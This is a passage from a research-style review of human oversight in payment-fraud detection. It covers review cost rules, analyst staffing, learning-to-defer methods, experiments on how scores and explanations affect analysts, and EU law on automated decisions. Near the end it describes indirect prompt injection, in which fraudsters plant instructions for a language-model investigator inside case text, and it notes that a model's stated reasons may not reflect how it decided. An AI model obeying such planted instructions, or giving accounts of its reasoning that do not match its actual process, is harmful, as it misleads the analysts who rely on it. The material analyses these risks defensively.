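The upper limit of 23.3% is less reliable than the lower one. The merchant's error rates are averages over a review band in which 15% of payments were fraudulent, and analysts with much stronger evidence would presumably refuse more of the frauds. At a fraud probability of 60%, a reviewer who still wrongly refused 12% of honest customers would have to catch 91% of frauds for a review to cost less than automatic refusal. We can't tell from the merchant's averages whether analysts would manage that. Even within the band, a modest improvement to catching 60% of frauds would make a reviewer worth using at fraud probabilities from 6.5% to 27.7%.

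The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. A firm that mistook the merchant's raw scores for probabilities would automatically refuse every case in the review band, even though review is the cheapest option at the band's actual fraud rate.

### Costs that the rule leaves out

In the illustration, the firm automatically refuses a payment with a 25% chance of being fraudulent, even though three out of four such customers are honest. Refusing is cheapest for the firm because it counts only its own loss of 60, but a customer who can't pay a deposit or open an account may lose far more.

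Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the customer 240, bringing the total cost to 300. Review is then worth its cost when the probability of fraud is between 22.3% and 62.2%. A case at 40%, which the firm would have refused automatically, now goes to a person. A case at 15%, which the firm would have sent for review, is now approved automatically, because the expected harm from a reviewer who refuses 12% of honest customers outweighs the benefit of review. Counting harm to customers therefore favours approving doubtful cases and doesn't always mean more review.

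A firm can also be too lenient if it leaves out some costs. When a thief persuades someone to make a transfer, the victim may bear the loss instead of the bank. A bank that counts only its own losses will set the cost of a missed fraud too low and approve too many transfers.

The costs in published work often come from a performance target, with no measurement of harm. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, a dataset of simulated bank account applications, set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of honest applicants. That threshold was 0.051. They then used the break-even formula in reverse:

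W / M = threshold / (1 − threshold) = 0.051 / 0.949 = 0.054

This makes a missed fraud count about 19 times as much as a wrongful refusal. According to the same paper, refused applicants may be left without a bank account or access to credit. If the harm is that serious, a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to justify, and it follows only from the choice of 5%.

Reviews also have benefits that the rule doesn't include, such as providing labels and making checks harder for fraudsters to predict. For the most serious actions, such as stopping a benefit that someone lives on, an organisation may reasonably refuse to assign a monetary value to mistakes and require a person to decide, whatever the score. Where the law requires a person to decide, the organisation must comply regardless of the calculation.

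### Ranking cases when staff are short

The rule assumes that an analyst is always available. If more cases are worth reviewing than analysts can handle, the firm should start with those where a review saves the most compared with the cheaper automatic option. In the illustration, that saving is 3.3 at a fraud probability of 10%, 13.7 at 16.7% and 6.8 at 20%. The saving is greatest where approval and refusal cost the same, because the automatic decision is most expensive there.

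Reviewing the highest-scoring payments first is therefore a mistake if the system can refuse payments itself. Reviewing a payment with a 60% chance of fraud costs 75 more than refusing it. That order makes sense only if every payment goes through unless a person stops it, because the saving from review then rises steadily with the probability of fraud.

The amount at stake matters too. Sharma recommends that firms consider expected loss and review capacity when designing their queues. With the merchant's cost weights, the analysts' error rates and a review cost of 5, reviewing a payment of 1,000 with a 10% chance of fraud saves about 57. Reviewing a payment of 50 with a 20% chance saves only about 6, although its score is higher. At the review band's average fraud rate of 15%, a payment must exceed about 36 to justify a review. If some cases take much longer than others, the firm should rank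 cases by the saving per minute of analyst time.

Even when analysts can handle the average workload, long delays can build up at busy times. Suppose five analysts take six minutes per case, so they can handle 50 alerts an hour. If 70 alerts arrive each hour during the evening, the queue grows by 20 every hour. After 75 minutes, 25 cases are waiting, and a new alert will wait half an hour. If the firm can hold a payment for only 30 minutes, holds on later payments will start to expire before anyone reviews them.

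### Payments that settle in seconds

Pix transfers settle within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. In one case from the central bank's training material, the stolen money left the receiving accounts within two to four minutes. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, so any human review has to happen in that time.

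Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim, a simulation with about 1.08 million accounts, to study this problem. Each transfer goes through, waits for an analyst or is refused automatically. If no analyst has decided on a waiting transfer by the end of the hold, it goes through.

The simulation assumes that analysts take a median of six minutes per case and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate transfers, a quarter of the rate in the merchant study. It also assumes that they catch 85% of account takeovers and 50% to 60% of other frauds, or about 61% of all frauds in the assumed mix. The staffing results depend on these service times and error rates, which no public data supports.

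Scheduling more analysts at busy times, while keeping total working hours the same, reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%. The size of the reduction depends on the assumptions, but the queue described above gives reason to expect one. The change requires neither more staff nor a better model.

The simulation also compared two rules for choosing which cases to review. One used two fixed thresholds, with review above the lower one and automatic refusal above the higher one. The other had no automatic refusals and raised its review threshold as the queue grew.

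| | Fixed thresholds, six analysts | Fixed thresholds, three analysts | Queue-aware, six analysts | Queue-aware, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' money lost | 12.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% | 31.4% |
| Stopped at the victim's own transfer | 56.5% | 24.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| Kept within reach by stopping a later transfer | 23.0% | 27.4% | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| Alerts that expired | 2% | 77% | 1% | 12% |

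With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the money. With six analysts, who could keep up with the alerts, the fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule because it also refused the most suspicious transfers without using anyone's time. With three analysts, victims lost about the same amount under either rule. The queue-aware rule appeared better in an early run with four analysts, but ten new simulations did not confirm this.

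The equal losses with three analysts probably overstate how well the fixed rule would work for a single bank. The rule made up for missing the victim's transfer by stopping the thieves' onward transfers, which is possible in PixSim because every bank uses the same rule. The second row, where the queue-aware rule stopped 40.2% and the fixed rule 24.4%, is more relevant to a bank acting alone.

Over 20 days with six analysts, the fixed rule led to 404 wrongful refusals. Analysts made 361 of them and the other 43 were automatic. That balance depended on a very accurate model. When the researchers added enough noise to the scores, so many payments reached the maximum score that the rule automatically refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers. An organisation that lets a system refuse payments should therefore limit how many the system can refuse in an hour before a person intervenes.

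PixSim's absolute figures may not be accurate. Its simulated recovery rate for 2025 was 9.6%, close to the real 9.0%, but it did not reproduce the real figures for February to April 2026. Nobody has published how much fraud banks prevent by scoring outgoing Pix payments, so the simulated losses can't be checked against real data.

### Learning which cases to send to which person

One analyst may be good at spotting stolen cards and another at spotting false identities, so it can matter who reviews a case. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a system learns from past decisions whether to decide a case itself or pass it to a person, and which person to choose. A simpler approach, rejection learning, passes on the cases the model is least certain about, without considering who will review them.

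Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF, developed mainly at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to decide that case correctly. It learns from past cases that each had a verdict from only one analyst, which is usually all that a firm has.
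3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so that the expected number of correct decisions is as high as possible without exceeding anyone's workload. During training, cases with costlier errors count for more.

Assigning the batch together can produce more correct decisions than assigning cases one at a time, because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Ana has a 90% chance of being right on the first case and 85% on the second, while Ben has 85% and 50%. A system that takes the cases in order assigns the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.4 correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises that to 1.7.

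Testing such a method properly requires every analyst's verdict on every test case, which is expensive to collect. The Feedzai researchers therefore simulated the analysts. Each simulated analyst gives a wrong answer with a probability that depends on the application's details and the model's score. The applications are also synthetic, generated from real ones.

FiFAR, the earlier of the two projects, has 50 simulated analysts. Some follow the model's score closely, some use few details, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. Alves and colleagues compared rejection learning, which assigned cases to analysts at random, with two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes. The model alone made errors equivalent to 918 missed frauds, with wrongful refusals converted at the ratio above. With all 50 analysts available, the total was 746 to 768 for random assignment, depending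 on workload and absences, and 765 to 790 for the two methods that predicted mistakes.

The simpler method therefore performed better, possibly because the past decisions included too few frauds for the system to learn which analysts were good at catching them. Modelling the analysts did help when every analyst on the team had simple habits, such as following the score. The improvement over the model alone is weak evidence of how real teams would perform, because the researchers chose how accurate the analysts would be.

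DeCCaF did better in its own tests, which used nine simulated analysts and about 2,900 past decisions from each. The researchers varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of errors to create six scenarios, each with 25 variations. In five scenarios, DeCCaF beat a rival method that trains a separate model for each analyst, and the sixth was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut costs by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with that rival. Compared with random assignment, it cut them by about 1% to 19%.

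These gains may not carry over to real analysts, whose mistakes could change with tiredness, training or new types of fraud. In the two scenarios where wrongful refusals cost least, the system's predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. DeCCaF still cost about 15% less than random assignment in one of them, and the researchers suggest that a system can gain just by choosing well which cases to leave to the classifier. If so, part of the benefit does not depend on predicting which analysts will be right.

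Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to staff, because the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then appear to perform worse than colleagues. The researchers suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and helps the system detect changes in an analyst's performance. Without these cases, if the system wrongly rates an analyst early on as bad at detecting false identities, it may never send that analyst another such case, and the rating may never be corrected.

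Learning to defer doesn't yet fit instant payments well. Zeimarani and colleagues note that existing methods choose only between two verdicts and don't account for a deadline after which the money is gone. DeCCaF's solver also needed up to a minute per batch. That is too slow for a payment that must settle in seconds, but it could be fast enough to divide payments the bank has already put on hold among reviewers.

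An automated investigator may also fail to refer the cases it gets wrong. The language model that Sharma tested could pass a case to a person but never did in 60 cases, even though it got 21 of them wrong. Sharma then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the language model disagreed with a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule sent two of the 21 errors to a person and left the other 19 to automatic decisions, even though Sharma had designed it after seeing those same cases.

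## What scores, explanations and written case reports do to reviewers' decisions

How well an analyst decides may depend on whether the screen shows only the details of a payment or also a fraud score, a feature attribution or a report written by a language model. Any of these additions could help the analyst notice something, but could also lead them to accept a conclusion without checking it.

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, with fraud analysts from the merchant described earlier. Both used payments from 2019. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how accurately professional fraud analysts decide with and without scores, explanations or written case reports. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) surveyed 18 works on language models in fraud detection and investigation.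 Only three had any evidence from human reviewers or users, and Gabani lists controlled tests of reviewers' results among the missing evidence. Gonzalez and Amo have described a planned experiment on fraud models, but it will measure people's trust in a model's output rather than the accuracy of their decisions.

### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, three professional analysts who already used the merchant's system approved or refused payments from the review band. The researchers selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent. In the first stage, the analysts saw only each payment's details and history. The second stage added the fraud score, and the third added an explanation from one of three tools.

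| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
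| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

The analysts worked a quarter faster with the score, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about the level of random guessing. With explanations, accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher than with the score alone, though still lower than with no model information. The researchers chose sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points, so the improvement from explanations could easily be due to chance.

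The fall in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.08, which is significant only at the 10% level the researchers used. The second group of payments was harder for these analysts, who approved most payments, because it contained more fraud. The published rates imply that there were 92 frauds among the 200 payments in the first group and 104 among 196 in the second, where four verdicts seem to be missing. If half of each group had been fraudulent, the same recall and false positive rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

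When the analysts saw the score, their agreement fell to the level expected by chance (a kappa of −0.02), although people who all follow the same score should agree more often. Only about one payment in eight was reviewed by all three analysts. The published percentages fit a shared set of 20 payments in each of the first two stages, with the analysts unanimous on 13 without the score and 9 with it. They also called 77% of the payments in the second stage legitimate, so they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. The drop therefore amounts to a few payments and is weak evidence that scores make analysts disagree.

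### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the merchant's actual review band, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 payments in each of seven groups. Two groups had fake explanations, to show whether any benefit came from an explanation's content or merely from having one on the screen. One kind listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4.

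| Information shown | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time | Escalated | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 10.0% |
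| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| With random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. They caught about the same share of frauds as before but refused fewer honest customers.

About four-fifths of the time saved came from escalating fewer payments. The recorded times include an assumed ten minutes for a senior analyst to check each escalated payment, which adds an average of 35 seconds per payment for analysts with data only and 13 for those with the score. Without that allowance, analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment with data only and 38 with the score. A firm whose senior analysts work faster would therefore save less time.

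None of the three real explanation methods measurably improved on showing analysts the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and the fake explanations gave similar results to the real ones. If the analysts had been learning something useful from the real explanations, they should have done worse with random ones.

The explanations may even have lowered recall, which was 49% with the score alone and between 30% and 41% in the five groups with explanations, real or fake. Each group contained only about 75 frauds, so none of these differences is conclusive on its own. For TreeSHAP, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 5. Pooling all five groups gives a fall of 12 points with a p-value of about 0.05, but nobody planned that comparison in advance, and the analysts reviewed these five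 groups after the others. The study was too small to rule out a serious loss of recall, so it does not show that explanations are harmless.

### Percent dollar regret

The last column of the table measures the money that wrong decisions cost the merchant, as a share of what it could have earned by deciding every payment correctly. With the cost weights described earlier, the formula is

percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

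The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself plus expected future purchases worth three times as much. The researchers based that estimate on customers returning to the merchant an average of 2.3 times within a year.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 85 legitimate and 15 fraudulent. The analyst refuses 10 of the legitimate payments and approves 8 of the frauds. The refusals cost 10 × 0.8 × $100 = $800, and the missed frauds cost 8 × 3 × $100 = $2,400. Perfect decisions would have earned 85 × 4 × $100 = $34,000, so percent dollar regret is $3,200 / $34,000, or 9.4%.

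This analyst is right about 82 of the 100 payments. Approving all of them would be right 85 times, but percent dollar regret would rise to 13.2% because all 15 frauds would go through. Refusing all of them would raise it to 20%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put the analyst below a system that approves every payment, even though the analyst saves the merchant money.

The score greatly improved accuracy but made little difference to the merchant, because it helped with the cheaper kind of error, refusing honest customers. In the example, refusing six fewer honest customers would save $480, while catching two more frauds would save $600. Percent dollar regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

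As with other value-weighted measures, one large payment can change the result a lot. If one of the eight missed frauds had been worth $1,000 instead of $100, percent dollar regret would have been 17.4%. This sensitivity makes real differences between groups of 500 payments hard to detect. The researchers also tried other cost weights, such as counting a missed fraud as one to six times the value of the payment, and found no significant difference between the groups with any combination of weights.

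Percent dollar regret leaves out the analysts' pay. An agency deciding on benefits would need a different measure, because it does not earn money from honest claimants.

### Why the two studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the different shares of fraud as a likely reason for the conflicting results. The published rates make it possible to check part of this explanation. If 15% of the payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent and the analysts had kept the same recall and false positive rates, their accuracy would have been:

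| Information shown | 2021 study, adjusted to 15% fraud | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With explanations | 78.1% to 80.5% | 80.9% to 83.2% |

The adjustment almost fully explains why accuracy without the score was so much lower in 2021, but not why the score reduced accuracy in one study and increased it in the other.

The analysts' expectations may explain some of the rest. The analysts were used to a review band in which about one payment in seven was fraudulent, but half of the payments in the 2021 sample were. A score that is correct at the usual fraud rate would have been much too low for that sample, so analysts who trusted it would have approved too many frauds. This is consistent with the fall in recall from 36% to 25% but not with the rise in the false positive rate, though that rise was small enough to be due to chance.

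Escalation probably mattered too, because analysts who were unsure in 2022 could pass the payment on instead of having to guess, as they had in 2021. They also had more experience of this kind of test in the second year.

The 2022 study better reflects what happens at the merchant, because it used the real fraud rate, larger groups and the choices that analysts actually have. Amarasinghe and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 with the same results. The 2021 finding may still apply when the share of fraud suddenly rises, for instance during an attack by a fraud ring, and the score no longer matches the cases, though neither study tested this directly.

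### What three analysts can show

Both experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones the merchant had. The researchers assigned payments at random but could not randomly assign analysts. Interviews after the second study suggest that the analysts worked very differently. One stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense, which saved time, while another read each explanation carefully and checked it. The average results may therefore not describe how any individual analyst performed.

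The order of the stages is a more serious problem. In both studies the analysts saw data only first, then the score, and then the explanations. Any improvement from practice would make the score look better than it is, and tiredness or boredom would make the explanations look worse. In the 2022 study, TreeSHAP explanations came first and the fake ones last. The researchers think the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which could be why TreeSHAP slowed them more than random inputs did. Mixing the conditions from one payment to the next would avoid this problem, although the analysts would have to keep adjusting to different screens.

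The analysts also received no feedback during the experiments, although in their normal work they regularly hear how well they are doing and see examples of their mistakes. With feedback, they might have learned which explanations to trust. One analyst found the experiment less stressful than real reviews because there were fewer payments, so the results may not apply when analysts have more payments to review.

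The assumption that senior analysts always decide correctly matters less. It favours the data-only group, which escalated the most payments. If the published accuracies count every escalation as correct, leaving escalations out would give 75.1% with data only and 81.8% with the score, a slightly larger advantage for the score than in the published figures.

A firm that reviews thousands of payments a week could run a larger test. It would need about 390 frauds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 49% to 59%. At a fraud rate of 15%, each group would need about 2,600 payments, which would take roughly 30 hours to review at 40 seconds each. The firm could take the payments from its normal queue and choose at random what the analyst sees for each one.

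### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not point out. An analyst makes an error of commission by refusing an honest customer because the score is high, and an error of omission by overlooking a suspicious delivery address because the explanation didn't list it. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore a system that is often right.

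Measuring automation bias requires two verdicts on the same case, one before the person sees the system's advice and one after. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, count the mistakes that people correct after seeing good advice separately from the correct judgements that they abandon after seeing bad advice. Suppose an analyst is right about 140 of 200 payments before seeing the score, then corrects 20 mistakes and abandons 12 correct verdicts because of it. Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, despite the 12 new errors. The merchant experiments recorded only one verdict per analyst for each payment, so they can't show how often the score led an analyst to abandon a correct verdict.

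In an online experiment, Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with the help of an AI system to test whether explanations helped them recognise bad advice. The explanations directly made people less likely to give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. But they also made the system seem more competent and led people to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both changes made people more likely to accept bad advice. The explanations had no comparable effect on how often people accepted good advice.

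Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than the volunteers and paid online workers in many experiments. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies of that kind that did find a bias had much weaker evidence for it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point also resisted wrong advice better than the general public. On easy identification tasks, their odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who look for crimes committed by the same offender frequently checked the AI system's suggestions with their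 traditional methods.

This may apply less to fraud analysts. A crime analyst can spend time comparing cases, while the merchant's analysts decided in less than a minute. Matschak and colleagues argue that people look for mental shortcuts when they make many similar decisions, when each decision carries little personal risk, and when it is hard to tell whether the advice was correct. Fraud review often meets all these conditions. Analysts may not learn for weeks that they approved a fraud, and may never learn that they refused an honest customer.

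Making it easier to disagree with the system may help reviewers correct its errors more than offering rewards does. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that performance incentives had no effect. A fraud-review screen that requires a written justification only when the analyst disagrees with the score would therefore probably encourage agreement. Requiring a short reason for every verdict, or not requiring reasons at all, would avoid that.

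Another remedy is for reviewers to record a verdict before seeing the score, as suggested earlier for experts who examine the model. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. Recording a verdict first would take longer, and it could also mean more work for senior staff at the merchant, where analysts without the score escalated more than twice as many payments. A firm could require it for only a random share of payments, which would also produce the pairs of verdicts needed to measure automation bias.

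According to the same summary, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests showing explanations that analysts can check quickly. An analyst can check "this card was first used at this address today" against the order history in seconds, but can't check a bare attribution that way. The merchant's analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data, and information about how accurate such explanations had been for earlier payments. One suggested putting all the important details in a single window, which might help even without an explanation.

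### Confidence and ratings

Asking analysts whether explanations help gives a misleading answer, though it is much easier than measuring their decisions. In the 2022 study, analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They also thought more highly of the information they had when it included an explanation. But they were no more accurate than with the score alone, and they escalated no fewer payments.

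The analysts were most often sure of their decisions with LIME, but the LIME group had the highest percent dollar regret. The difference in regret may be due to chance, but greater confidence didn't produce better results. The same analysts had liked LIME least in the 2021 study, so their opinions of an explainer were not stable.

People can apparently recognise a bad explanation without changing their decisions. The analysts rated the information on the screen much lower with fake explanations than with no explanation, even though the payment details and the score were still there. But they did not escalate more of these payments, and their results were about the same.

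Some newer studies still rely on ratings. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five professionals with experience in bank audit and compliance read SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions and rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two kinds of explanation. They preferred explanations that traced the path of the money to lists of inputs, which they said forced them to guess at the person's intentions. This preference is useful to designers, since investigators do think in terms of where money went. The paper also treats the ratings as confirmation that its explanations are ready for audits, but that does not follow from the professionals' preferences.

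### Language models as investigators

Besides explaining a score, a language model can look up records, compare a case with earlier ones and write a report that ends in a verdict. A reviewer needs to know whether that verdict is better than the original score.

In Sharma's test, described earlier, the language model Llama 3.3 70B judged 60 simulated payments that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. It was given the classifier's score and how closely each payment resembled known frauds and legitimate payments. It got 39 right (65.0%), while treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud got 43 right (71.7%).

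The classifier and the language model disagreed on eight cases, and the language model was right about only two of them. With so few disagreements, the difference could be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.29). In all eight cases, the classifier leaned towards fraud, while the language model labelled the payment legitimate because it most resembled a legitimate example.

One of these payments was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70, larger than 94% of withdrawals in the data. The receiving account had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine senders. The classifier gave the payment a score of 0.677. The language model's report listed this score as the strongest evidence and the nine senders as possibly suspicious, but it wrongly classified the payment as not fraud because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

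A busy analyst could easily accept that report. It includes the evidence on both sides, gives a reason for its conclusion and contains no obvious mistake. But it gives too much weight to one comparison, and an analyst would notice this only if they knew the comparison was unreliable. Sharma had clearly instructed the language model to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal, but this did not prevent the error.

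On the 58 cases that Sharma's escalation rule left to automatic decisions, the language model's accuracy was 67.2%, still below the classifier's accuracy on all 60. Sending a person every case where the two models disagreed would have escalated six of the language model's 21 errors and two of its correct verdicts. Its accuracy on the remaining 52 cases would have been 71.2%. The classifier made the other 15 errors too, so no rule based on disagreement could have caught them.

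The language model had little chance of correcting those shared mistakes. Sharma points out that all its tools drew on the same classifier and data, so it had no independent evidence. A senior analyst can get such evidence by phoning the customer. An automated investigator would probably be more useful if it could obtain facts the classifier never had, such as a delivery company's confirmation of an address. The test covers only one language model, one set of instructions and simulated data, and newer models may weigh the evidence better.

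*FAA Framework* (2025) reports a better result. Its language-model investigator examined 1,500 card-fraud alerts that the detector was uncertain about. This raised the detector's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 8.7% to 8.8% on two datasets with around half a million transactions. The two studies used different data, tools and measures, so comparing them doesn't show which result is typical. Gabani notes that the FAA evaluation covered the evidence and logic of 500 investigations but not response time, cost per decision or attempts to deceive the system.

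Deception is a danger because fraudsters write some of the text in a case file, such as the delivery instructions for an order or the description of an accident. They can include instructions addressed to the language model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In a large public competition that Gabani cites, all 13 leading models were vulnerable, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded. Even at 0.5%, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A human analyst who saw such an instruction in a delivery note would probably treat it as strong evidence of fraud.

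### Reviewing a written case report

Many proposed systems leave the final decision to a person. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe language-model agents that draft suspicious activity reports, in which banks tell the authorities about possible money laundering. Separate agents plan the work, identify the type of crime and gather outside information. Because language models can invent facts, another agent checks the drafts before human investigators review and refine them.

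That arrangement protects against errors only if the investigators find them. False statements are easier to catch than omissions, provided each statement links to the record it came from. To notice an account or a payment that the report leaves out, the investigator has to search the original records, which is the work the report was supposed to save. A fluent report may make that search seem unnecessary.

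The language model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its verdict. Gabani cites research in which models' accounts of their own reasoning differed sharply from feature attributions for the same decisions. An investigator should therefore treat the reasons as claims about the case to check against the records, not as a description of what the system did.

Some outputs are easier to check than prose. In *AMLBench* (2026), a set of tests based on real cases of cryptocurrency money laundering, an agent has to submit a list of the transfers it identifies as relevant and its reason for stopping the search. An investigator can verify each transfer on the list, and the reason for stopping helps show where the agent did not search.

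Sharma concludes that the language model should gather and organise evidence without deciding the case. Combined with the research on automation bias, this suggests showing the analyst the facts and their sources first, and the model's verdict only after the analyst has recorded their own. Sharma's study included no analysts, so it is unknown whether this works. A firm could test it by randomly dividing payments into three groups, with analysts seeing the ordinary records alone, the records plus the gathered facts, or the records plus the complete report and its verdict. The firm could compare the last two groups on cases where the verdict was wrong to see how many errors the report causes, and the first two to see whether the gathered facts save time.

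## Human checks required by law, and cases where they failed

The law sometimes prevents an organisation from placing human reviewers wherever it is cheapest. In Europe, data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and a newer law on AI adds duties for some public systems. Both rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. Official records of fraud controls in the United States and Britain show several ways this protection can fail.

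### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

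The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have no general exemption for fraud detection. Its recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, mention fraud and tax-evasion monitoring only as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. They give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Freezing an account that receives someone's wages would very likely count too, but refusing a sofa purchase probably would not, because the shopper can usually pay another way or buy elsewhere.

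A firm can't avoid Article 22 just by buying its scores from another company. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative report about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

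The CJEU was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Buyers of fraud scores often do not know how the scores are calculated either. The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a vendor whose fraud score leads a bank to close accounts.

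An organisation's own records show how much its staff rely on a score. At the merchant described earlier, the score alone decided the outcome for all payments that scored above 617. In the review band, the published results imply that analysts who saw the score refused about 18% of payments, so a score in that range did not determine the outcome.

### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, this information suggested that her credit was good.

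In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the applicant had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

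The words "actually applied" matter for post-hoc explanations because different tools often produce different explanations for the same score. An organisation that sends customers a tool's output should first check that the output is faithful to the model. The court did not discuss these tools, and it is still unsettled how closely an explanation has to match the model.

The explanation that the court suggested is also the kind most useful to a thief. But under the ruling, a company that wants to protect its trade secrets must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Article 23 of the GDPR also lets governments restrict the right to an explanation by law if this is necessary and proportionate. Fear of fraud may therefore justify leaving out some details, but not withholding the whole explanation.

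### Proposed changes to the GDPR

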